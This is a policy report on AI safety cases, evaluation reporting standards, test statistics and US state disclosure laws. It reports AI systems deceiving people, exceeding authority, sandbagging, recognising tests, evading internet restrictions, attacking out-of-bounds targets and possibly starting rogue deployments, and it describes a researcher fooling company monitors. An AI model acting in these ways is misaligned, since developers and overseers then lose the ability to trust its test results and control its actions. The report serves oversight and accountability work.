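Some doubts will remain in any honest safety case. The developer has to estimate the remaining risk, explain why it is acceptable and name whoever accepted it. Otherwise, a reviewer cannot tell whether someone considered the risk and accepted it or forgot about it. DeepMind called its own defeaters important but said it expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the risk, but they found no estimate of it and no reason for accepting it.

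In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier. The Nimrod Review (2009), led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that BAE Systems had handed over the case with many hazards still open or unclassified, often recommending only further work. The ministry's project team accepted the case, and the independent adviser, QinetiQ, supported the sign-off without checking the work properly. The review concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the deaths.

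He thought many of the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI developer could easily make the same assumption about a model that has been in use for six months without a disaster. If someone had been required to sign for each open hazard by name and give a reason, the ministry would have found the hazards much harder to overlook.

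### When the case lapses

If a safety case has no expiry condition, a developer may rely on it for a different system from the one a reviewer approved. DeepMind limited its case to "immediate successors" within four months. A time limit helps, but a developer can give a model new tools in a week. Barrett and colleagues want developers to tie the limit to observable changes, such as a new version, a jump in test scores or a wider group of users. They also want developers to keep collecting reports of odd behaviour and near misses after deployment and use them to revise the case.

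They had a particular reason to worry about DeepMind's argument, which relied on the model lacking certain abilities. A model that plans well, knows its situation and understands what people are thinking is more useful but also better equipped to scheme, so DeepMind would be working to build many of the abilities that its argument required the model to lack. A safety case that argues from inability must state clearly which new behaviour would invalidate it.

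### Decisions made before the tests

DeepMind wrote its case about a finished model. Barrett and colleagues object that companies in industries such as aviation and medical devices must show that they designed and managed a product properly, as well as test it. They recommend that developers give reviewers the engineering records behind a case, including how they identified hazards and set safety requirements. If a developer must keep evidence confidential, it should at least say that the evidence exists and what part it plays in the argument. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to say how confident they are in the top claim, or at least which parts of the case they consider weakest. The organization should take responsibility for the case as its author, and its staff should be able to criticize the case without fear of blame.

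Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize AI safety cases for neglecting decisions made earlier in development. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly used the term for an argument that a developer assembles after training, shortly before deploying the model. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they don't crash in tests.

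They would want a case to cover decisions such as whether to change training to limit what a model learns about weapons, or whether to adopt a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A developer can measure the effects of these decisions in its final tests, but by then the decisions may be expensive to reverse.

Feakins and colleagues also question the usual justification for AI safety cases, which is that industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use them. They argue that AI researchers who borrow the name but leave out the methods cannot claim support from those industries' experience. This seems right, but it does not show that the methods work. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence either way, and the Nimrod's flawed safety case came from an industry that knew the methods well. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the danger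 of "paper safety", meaning safety cases that only rubber-stamp what a company has already decided.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI took up part of this idea on September 28, 2026, shortly after one of its agents got around the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that OpenAI should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for doing tasks well. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

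Some of OpenAI's guidelines correspond to parts that Barrett and colleagues had found missing from DeepMind's case. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, the documentation must cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause every affected run.

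A safety case under OpenAI's guidelines has named people who accept the risk, a written list of defeaters and a condition under which the case lapses. But according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wrote that the guidelines would put OpenAI "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully implemented them. He still did not think they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that the decision would not rest with one level of management. He was also uneasy about the habit of enumerating risks, presumably because the worst one may be a risk that nobody has listed.

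OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before public release. It said the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. The word "may" leaves open who has to accept the risk in a given case.

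Some of the claims that outsiders will check are admirably specific. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside groups whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo will assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out subversion;
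- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A single confirmed attempt would refute the third claim. The second claim depends more on judgement, because OpenAI and a critic could disagree about whether a test was strong.

### Do engineers' methods suit AI?

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, doubts that methods from safety engineering suit systems that may work against the people running them. Engineers mostly deal with parts that fail by accident. An engine that runs for 1,000 hours on a test stand will probably run about as well on a wing, because it can't detect a test and behave differently. A scheming model might behave well in every test and badly once it has an opportunity, so its test results would be weak evidence about the risk.

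Feakins and colleagues unintentionally lend Shlegeris some support by noting that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases apart, and by citing earlier work on how hard it is to apply the method to security. But his doubt affects the evidence a case needs more than the list of things it must state. A developer defending against an attacker still has to say what it is protecting, how the attacker might get in and what would make it change its defences. Barrett and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted part of the system when analysing what it could do with powerful tools. OpenAI says it sets teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment. If they fail, this mainly shows that attackers of about that ability fail, so the developer also has to explain why the model it wants to contain is no better at such attacks.

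Feakins and colleagues report a different worry from Ryan Greenblatt, who is also at Redwood. He thinks that safety cases make people reason worse (bad "epistemic effects") and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The effect on reasoning is plausible, because an employee whose task is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to the kind AI researchers have been writing. This only partly answers the criticism, because a company in a hurry is likely to write the kind Greenblatt criticizes. Barrett and colleagues offer a more practical remedy. They assumed from the start that their job was to show the system was unsafe, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends as a cure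 for confirmation bias. OpenAI's dissent report gives somebody a similar job, although that person works for the company.

None of this shows that writing a safety case helps its authors think. The two reviewers who weighed DeepMind's evidence said the process was valuable because it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, even though they could not directly use the results. But they were examining another organization's case and had no model to release.

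## What a system card must report about its tests

A test score can mislead readers if they don't know how the developer obtained it. In 2025 OpenAI tested its o3 model on questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggests that the new model was no more capable. But OpenAI had asked the models to choose one right answer from a list. When SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later asked both models to find every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that the easier version had reached its ceiling, so it could no longer show a difference. OpenAI disclosed the format but didn't warn readers that it might hide a difference between the models, though SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method.

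### What readers need to know about a score

A developer should first explain why its test bears on the danger. Developers test for biological risk mostly by asking models questions, but an attacker has to do physical work in a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that current tests arguably miss important physical obstacles and are not strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Epoch still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible. The same evidence would not have justified removing safeguards, so a developer that uses a test result to reassure people needs a closer connection between the test and the danger.

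Readers also need to see a sample question. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Reed and his co-authors could not tell from the description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, two very different abilities. One example would have helped. Anthropic could have published it with anything dangerous blacked out and kept the other 32 questions private.

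The developer should name the exact version it tested, since it may test a partly trained model and release a later one. It should also report which safeguards were on and how it tried to elicit the model's abilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier tests treated models like chatbots. A model that can use tools and work for hours may be able to do much more than its answer to a single question shows.

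A system card must also report how the test answers were graded. If people graded them, readers need to know who those people were and how often they agreed. If another AI model did, readers need to know how its grades compare with those of human experts. An AI grader that misses half of the harmful answers will make the failure rate look half as high as it is.

A score of 60% could be alarming or reassuring, depending on how well people do on the same questions. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts, which Stein-Perlman had also criticized. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. DeepMind's chart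 showed gradual improvement over older models, but the same results next to the experts' scores suggest that the model might be dangerous.

Readers also need a measure of uncertainty, especially when a developer says a new model is safer than the last one. Suppose the old model gives 12 harmful answers to 300 requests and the new one gives six. The measured failure rate has halved, but if both models really fail 3% of the time, chance alone will produce a gap at least this big roughly one time in five. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail and treat the resulting rates as well-founded probabilities, while ignoring how severe the failures are.

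Finally, the developer should settle before testing which result would change its decision, and report that result in the system card. Otherwise it can change the threshold after seeing the score. A company that would have been worried by 70% may see a score of 74%, notice several things wrong with the test, and conclude that the real danger begins at 85%. The criticisms may be right, but readers can't tell whether the company would have found them as persuasive if the model had scored 60%.

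### The STREAM standard

Most of these demands appear in STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and drew up after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Version 1 covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) about chemical and biological risks. It does not cover red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, or trials of how much a model helps novices, although the paper offers preliminary guidance on those trials.

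STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat the test concerns; any results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability; an example question and response |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions; how it made and checked the marking criteria; for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how often they agreed; for an AI grader, which model it used, how it worked and whether anyone compared it with other graders |
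| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version; the safeguards active during the test; the techniques used to bring out the model's ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Representative scores; uncertainty and the number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | For a human baseline, who took part, how they scored and how the testers got their best work; if there was none, the reason and another comparison |
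| Interpretation | 5 | A conclusion connected to the evidence; what would prove it false, and whether the developer registered this beforehand; predictions about near-future models; the time allowed for interpreting results before release; notable disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28, because some are alternatives. For example, a developer must either provide a human baseline or explain why it lacks one.

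To score a report, an assessor checks each benchmark separately against the criteria in the first five groups. A benchmark partially satisfies a criterion if the report includes everything the rubric lists as the minimum, and fully satisfies it if the report also includes all or most of the details listed for full credit. The assessor applies the interpretation criteria once, to the whole report.

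Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer leave these out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. An assessor can then give the developer credit for the details it left out.

STREAM measures how well a developer reports its tests, not whether the tests are any good. A developer could get full marks for describing a useless test perfectly, but this matters less than it seems because a reader with a full description can see that the test is useless. McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test, even with a very detailed report, if they lack the private model or questions. Developers usually write these reports in a hurry, with several teams running tests shortly before a release, so a checklist may help even a company that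 has nothing to hide.

### How three reports scored

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues compared three reports from that spring against STREAM. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were chosen partly because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their best models, or had written too little about these risks for a comparison.

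The scores varied even within a report. OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions about biological threats. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23. Google DeepMind satisfied at most 5 of 19 criteria for any test.

When Reed and colleagues took the best example of each criterion from the three reports, the total rose to 16 of 23, with eight fully satisfied. (They count 23 here rather than 28, apparently because of the alternatives.) So the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. For example, all three used some version of the virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. Some of the missing details, such as the number of questions, were already in the papers that introduced the benchmarks.

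None of the three reports met the other seven criteria. The researchers particularly noted that the reports lacked sample questions, full details of elicitation, and specific conditions that would prove the company's conclusion false. These conditions are perhaps the most important of the three. They are also among the easiest to supply, since they take only a sentence or two, but stating them commits the company to a decision it may later regret. Companies may have withheld elicitation details to avoid helping people misuse their models.

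All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they were scoring companies against their own standard. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately and wrote down their reasons, then all three met to settle disagreements, sometimes by majority vote. They also sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. The companies had published their reports before STREAM existed, so a low score doesn't mean that a company ignored the standard. The totals give every criterion the same weight. A report that includes the number of questions but omits what would show its conclusion to be wrong scores the same as a report that does the reverse, though readers would learn much more from the second.

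Newer cards include some of the missing information, such as the expert scores in OpenAI's card for Astra, but these additions don't show how the whole card would score.

### Who ran the test

A developer's description of a test can be complete and still leave out who ran it and on what terms. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that evaluation reports cover six features:

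- the auditors' expertise and background;
- what they evaluated, and when the findings would become obsolete;
- their method;
- their access to the model, time, money and computing power;
- how they were chosen and paid;
- who reviewed their work, and how readers can report errors.

For each of these, the testers should also justify their choices, state their assumptions, and describe the limits of their findings. A developer can put all this in its system card instead of a separate document.

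The researchers scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving each feature zero if it was absent, one for minimal information and two for comprehensive information. The average score was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for access and only 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection and payment. Twelve reports included some information about the testers' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record of running evaluations.

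Outside testers did no better on integrity. In the table, all seven reports from METR, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero, and the only three reports that scored above zero came from developers. A US court would make a hired expert disclose her pay. When a report omits disclosures like this, readers cannot check whether the tester had a conflict of interest, though the omission does not show that there was one.

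METR now supplies some of this information. It says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. So METR does not need a developer's fee, but it often needs the developer's cooperation. Even an unpaid tester has some reason to avoid offending a company if it wants access to the next model.

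Readers need to know what access testers had so that they can discount a clean result when access was limited, as Apollo discounted its own after three days with Astra. STREAM scored only the reporting, as did Staufer and colleagues, so a report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

### What a clean result proves

The calculations in this part are this report's own. If a developer sends a model 300 dangerous requests and the model refuses them all, that does not rule out occasional failures, just as in the invented test of 40 programs.

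If p is the true chance of failure on one request and the trials are independent, the same calculation gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%, which statisticians call a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher than 1%, a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below 1% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what else we know about the model. For a clean result, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound.

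If users send the model a million similar requests a day, a failure rate of up to 1% could mean as many as 10,000 failures a day. The model may fail far less often, or never, but the test is too small to show it. To lower the bound to ten failures a day, the developer would need 300,000 trials without a failure, and to lower it to one a day, three million.

One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%, which may be a smaller difference than people expect. A developer should therefore not make too much of having zero failures, or be too afraid to publish a result with one. The number of trials matters more than readers would guess from a card that reports only that the model "passed".

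The number of failures also depends on how many requests resemble those in the test. If a model receives a million requests a day and one in a thousand is similar, a 1% failure rate would allow ten failures a day among those 1,000 requests. Ten failures would hardly matter if they were rude replies, but would be a disaster if they were working recipes for a nerve agent. A developer should report the number of trials and the upper bound on the failure rate, estimate how many similar requests it expects, and say how bad each failure could be.

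### Independence and resemblance to real use

The calculation assumes that each trial gives new information. Test writers often start with a few requests and reword them. If the 300 trials were ten requests, each worded in 30 ways, and the model always treated the wordings of each request alike, the developer would have only ten independent trials. Solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 then gives an upper bound of about 26% instead of 1%. In practice, the bound will usually fall between these two figures, because a model may refuse one wording of a request and accept another. A reader can't work out where it falls unless the developer reports how many different scenarios it used and how much the results varied between them.

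It also assumes that the test resembles real use, which the developer can't establish by running more trials. We would learn little from three million polite requests for a bomb recipe about how the model responds to a user who spends an hour disguising what he wants.

Attackers also try again when they fail. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past a safeguard, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Similarly, a model that gives a harmful reply 1% of the time will give at least one in nearly 10% of ten-reply conversations, if the replies are independent. The replies probably aren't independent, since a user can build on each answer.

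A small change to a test can greatly change its results. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, clearer instructions almost stopped Astra's attacks on out-of-bounds targets, so neither the original test nor the one with clearer instructions gives Astra's general rate of misbehaviour. To predict how a model will behave after release, a developer has to say which instructions its customers are likely to give.

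*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the main assumptions behind their evaluations as part of any safety plan. In the example above, the developer would have to justify at least the assumptions that its 300 trials were independent and that its test requests were like those of real users. It could support the second by collecting real attempts at misuse and checking whether the test had missed any common type. That check would not cover attacks that nobody has tried yet.

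### When the model may recognize the test

A dangerous request in a test is roughly the same as one from a real criminal, but alignment tests are harder to make realistic. Testers put a model in an invented situation where it could lie, sabotage work or evade supervision, and see whether it does. A model that recognizes the test may behave well for that reason alone.

Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 300 alignment tests but recognizes 150 of them as tests. If those 150 are uninformative, the upper bound on its misbehavior rate only doubles, from about 1% to 2%. But testers usually detect this recognition from the model's written reasoning. If the model also recognized another 120 without mentioning it, only 30 informative tests remain and the bound rises to almost 10%. Those 30 may also be unrepresentative, since the scenarios most likely to elicit misbehavior may be the ones that look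 most artificial. If the model recognized all 300, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real.

A model that recognizes a capability test can distort its results as well. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers the possibility that a model might deliberately score low on a test of dangerous abilities because someone told it to, or because a low score would improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. The low score would then come from the kind of model Anthropic most wants to catch.

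Staged tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* reports that Claude Opus 4, when told the year was 2028 and it was a misaligned superintelligence, readily played the part. Bad behaviour in an invented scenario may therefore be closer to role-play than to a real plan. A developer should publish enough of the scenario for readers to judge what the model had reason to believe.

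Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a safety argument depends on whether the model thinks it is being tested. Apollo received an early version on January 24, 2026, and another two days later. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often said that it was being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo gave this as a reason for not drawing conclusions about the model's alignment. Apollo later reached a similar view of Astra.

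Anthropic also used an AI grader to look for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic thought the model was unlikely to sandbag without mentioning it in its visible reasoning. Thezvi objected that this assumption might fail exactly when a model became dangerous. A grader that reads transcripts cannot find sandbagging that leaves no trace in them, so a larger sample would not answer his objection. Another method might answer it, such as retraining the model on the dangerous task to see if its score jumps.

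METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's wider argument about Opus 4.6. METR had an unredacted copy of the report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found significant problems with some of Anthropic's reasoning.

METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios without deeply analysing whether and how the model's behaviour changed when it recognized them. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, so the assessment had probably missed other cases too.

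METR also noted that Anthropic never said, even roughly, what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its claim that the model lacked dangerous goals. METR rated this a minor issue, but it seems more serious for readers who, unlike METR, can't ask Anthropic questions. Without such a limit, Anthropic can describe almost any isolated incident as compatible with its conclusion. Anthropic could have said, for example, that it would withdraw the claim if it found one case of the model hiding its actions from a monitor to gain lasting power.

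Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what the model could do by itself was a small survey of its own employees. METR doubted that a survey would reliably catch new abilities and wanted more falsifiable predictions about long tasks.

METR wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A system card published on release day can't include this kind of evidence. Such evidence is also easy to overrate, because a few weeks without a major incident are poor evidence about a rare disaster or a model that is waiting for a better opportunity.

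### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR relied much more on real behaviour in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Its researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researchers collected incidents from system cards, the companies' private reports, and METR's own tests in which models had cheated. They judged each incident by how far the model had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it had done to avoid detection. They gave little weight to benchmarks of a model's tendency to misbehave or to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

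METR found that models given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to finish it. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no model that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

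Incidents are good evidence that a model can misbehave outside a test, but worse evidence of how often it does. Ten incidents would be alarming in a thousand tasks but not in a billion, and a list of incidents doesn't include the number of tasks. It also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or that a company chose not to report. Alignment tests have a known number of trials, so a system card should report both test results and incidents, along with how staff looked for incidents and roughly how much activity they searched.

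METR also tested Anthropic's defences without relying on a model to behave naturally. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It inferred that such an attack would be very hard for current models, because even the best still had to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks.

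Unlike a model, a person playing the attacker has no reason to sandbag. The inference about models depends on their reasoning staying readable, and OpenAI later found that Astra's reasoning gave a monitor less information than its predecessor's. A developer that relies on METR's finding for a newer model should show that the newer model's reasoning is still readable.

METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its public release. It carried out a second such exercise between August and October 2026. The argument for company-wide assessments is strong where the danger comes from models a company uses internally, perhaps months before a system card exists. But members of the public deciding whether to use a particular model still need that model's test results.

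### Anthropic's advice on building tests

On November 13, 2026, Anthropic accepted many of these criticisms in its published recommendations for safety evaluations. Ryan quotes the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Anthropic also said that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Small choices, such as the order of answers in a multiple-choice test, can change the result.

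Anthropic wants developers to measure both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score on a test that counted refusals, but it would also turn away a person who needed help. Anthropic also recommends testing whole conversations, with one AI model playing the user and adapting to the replies. In an example Kumari describes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a user gradually presents a romance scam as a way to help a widowed relative find a wealthy partner. Under Anthropic's method, the model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point.

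Anthropic warns that AI graders can mark a harmful answer as safe because it contains a warning, and that they may favour models from their own developer. It recommends checking the graders against human experts. It also suggests using new questions, since a model may have seen the old ones in training, and documenting the set-up so that others can repeat the test.

Some of this advice is hard to combine. After its models caused incidents during testing, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. This was a sensible precaution, but removing internet access makes a test less realistic and may make it easier for the model to recognize. Developers that make the same choice should tell readers which real uses the test no longer covers.

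Anthropic's three priorities are to define what a test measures before running it, check AI graders against people, and report uncertainty. Following them would correct several of the omissions that Reed and colleagues found. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* had given outside researchers similar advice, to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail. But a rule for marking one answer does not set how many failures would stop a release. A developer could follow all three priorities, find that its model fails 4% of the time, and only then decide that 5% is acceptable.

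## What statutes, codes and investor law require developers to disclose

A developer can ignore STREAM or Anthropic's advice on tests without breaking any law. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on what large AI developers must publish, and the European Commission has released a code of practice that several developers have signed. Much older investor law also limits what companies can say about their models.

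Suppose a large developer publishes this invented notice with a new model:

> We assessed the model for catastrophic risk under our safety framework. The assessments found the risk acceptable. Two outside organizations took part. We also applied the safeguards the framework requires.

The notice gives a conclusion but no test result that a doubter could check, and it does not specify what finding would have made the risk unacceptable. The answers below cover whether each law would let the developer publish only this notice. They are this report's own readings, and a court might read the laws differently.

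### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition seems to exclude cyberattacks in which a criminal closely directs the model, although system cards discuss that danger at length.

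Every covered developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The basic report has seven items, such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses, and none of them is a test result. A large developer must add summaries of four more things:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
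- other steps it took to follow its safety framework.

It can put all of this in its system card.

The invented notice has one sentence for each of the four items on SB 53's list. That might meet the law's literal requirements, which do not set a length for a summary or call for the name of a test, a score or a reason. California's attorney general could reply that "the risk is acceptable" is a verdict and not a result, that courts must construe the law liberally, and that the California Legislature wanted the public to have "timely and accurate information". This is a good argument for making the developer publish some results, but a weaker one for making the developer explain them, because the list does not mention reasons. The law encourages developers to match the industry's best practice in these reports but expressly does not require it.

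A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish a justification within 30 days, and a developer that redacts a document must generally say why. But the legislature did not require developers to explain why they think a model is safe enough to release.

A developer's own framework could add to what SB 53 requires it to disclose. The law requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards before a release. The developer must then comply with what it wrote, so a promise to publish its reasons for each release would become a legal duty. But this rule also gives developers a reason to promise little, because a promise to withhold any model that scores above 60% on a certain test is much easier to break than a promise to consider all relevant evidence.

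SB 53 sets a different standard for reporting critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The developer must report the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, which is almost the wording of federal Rule 8. Brief notice makes sense here because the state wants the report quickly and the developer can amend it later. A transparency report, by contrast, accompanies a decision that the developer has had months to consider.

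### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements may do more to limit bare assurances. The ban covers a developer's statements about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. It is not limited to transparency reports, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews too.

If the developer's staff had privately concluded the risk was unacceptable, the second sentence of the notice would be false. The third sentence could mislead even if true. If both outside organizations had told the developer they had too little time to learn anything, readers would still naturally take their participation as support for the conclusion, and the developer would know it was not.

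There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An engineer who sincerely believes a model is safe but has never tested it acts in good faith, but a court may well find her statement unreasonable. The exception therefore gives developers a reason to have evidence, but does not require them to publish it.

Lawmakers added this exception late, in amendments of September 2025 that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another analysis by the committee.

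Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only against large developers. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but does not face this penalty.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. In a memorandum that month, she objected to its broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then agreed to replace the text with one close to California's. She signed the replacement on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

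New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), as printed in January, requires a large developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. A framework that said "we set thresholds in consultation with experts" might therefore satisfy California's requirement but not New York's. The two states have the same list for the transparency report and the same ban on misleading statements, with the same exception, so the invented notice would fare about the same in both.

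New York could still become stricter without a new statute, because the Act creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can make rules, including additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could try to use this power to make developers explain why they consider a model's risk acceptable. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, but private citizens cannot sue under the Act. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

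### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it goes further than the other two states' laws because it requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

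The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's list for the transparency report and adds that the summaries must be machine-readable, to help people verify claims about models. That format would make a table of scores easier to verify, but not the invented notice.

The auditor must say whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviation and the rationale for it, and assess the developer's internal controls. The audit report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, describe the method and the kind of information they examined, and be signed by the lead auditor. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a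 copy with any permitted redactions.

These rules would require much of the information that Staufer and colleagues found missing from evaluation reports. Illinois requires auditors to explain more about their audits than developers must explain about their models.

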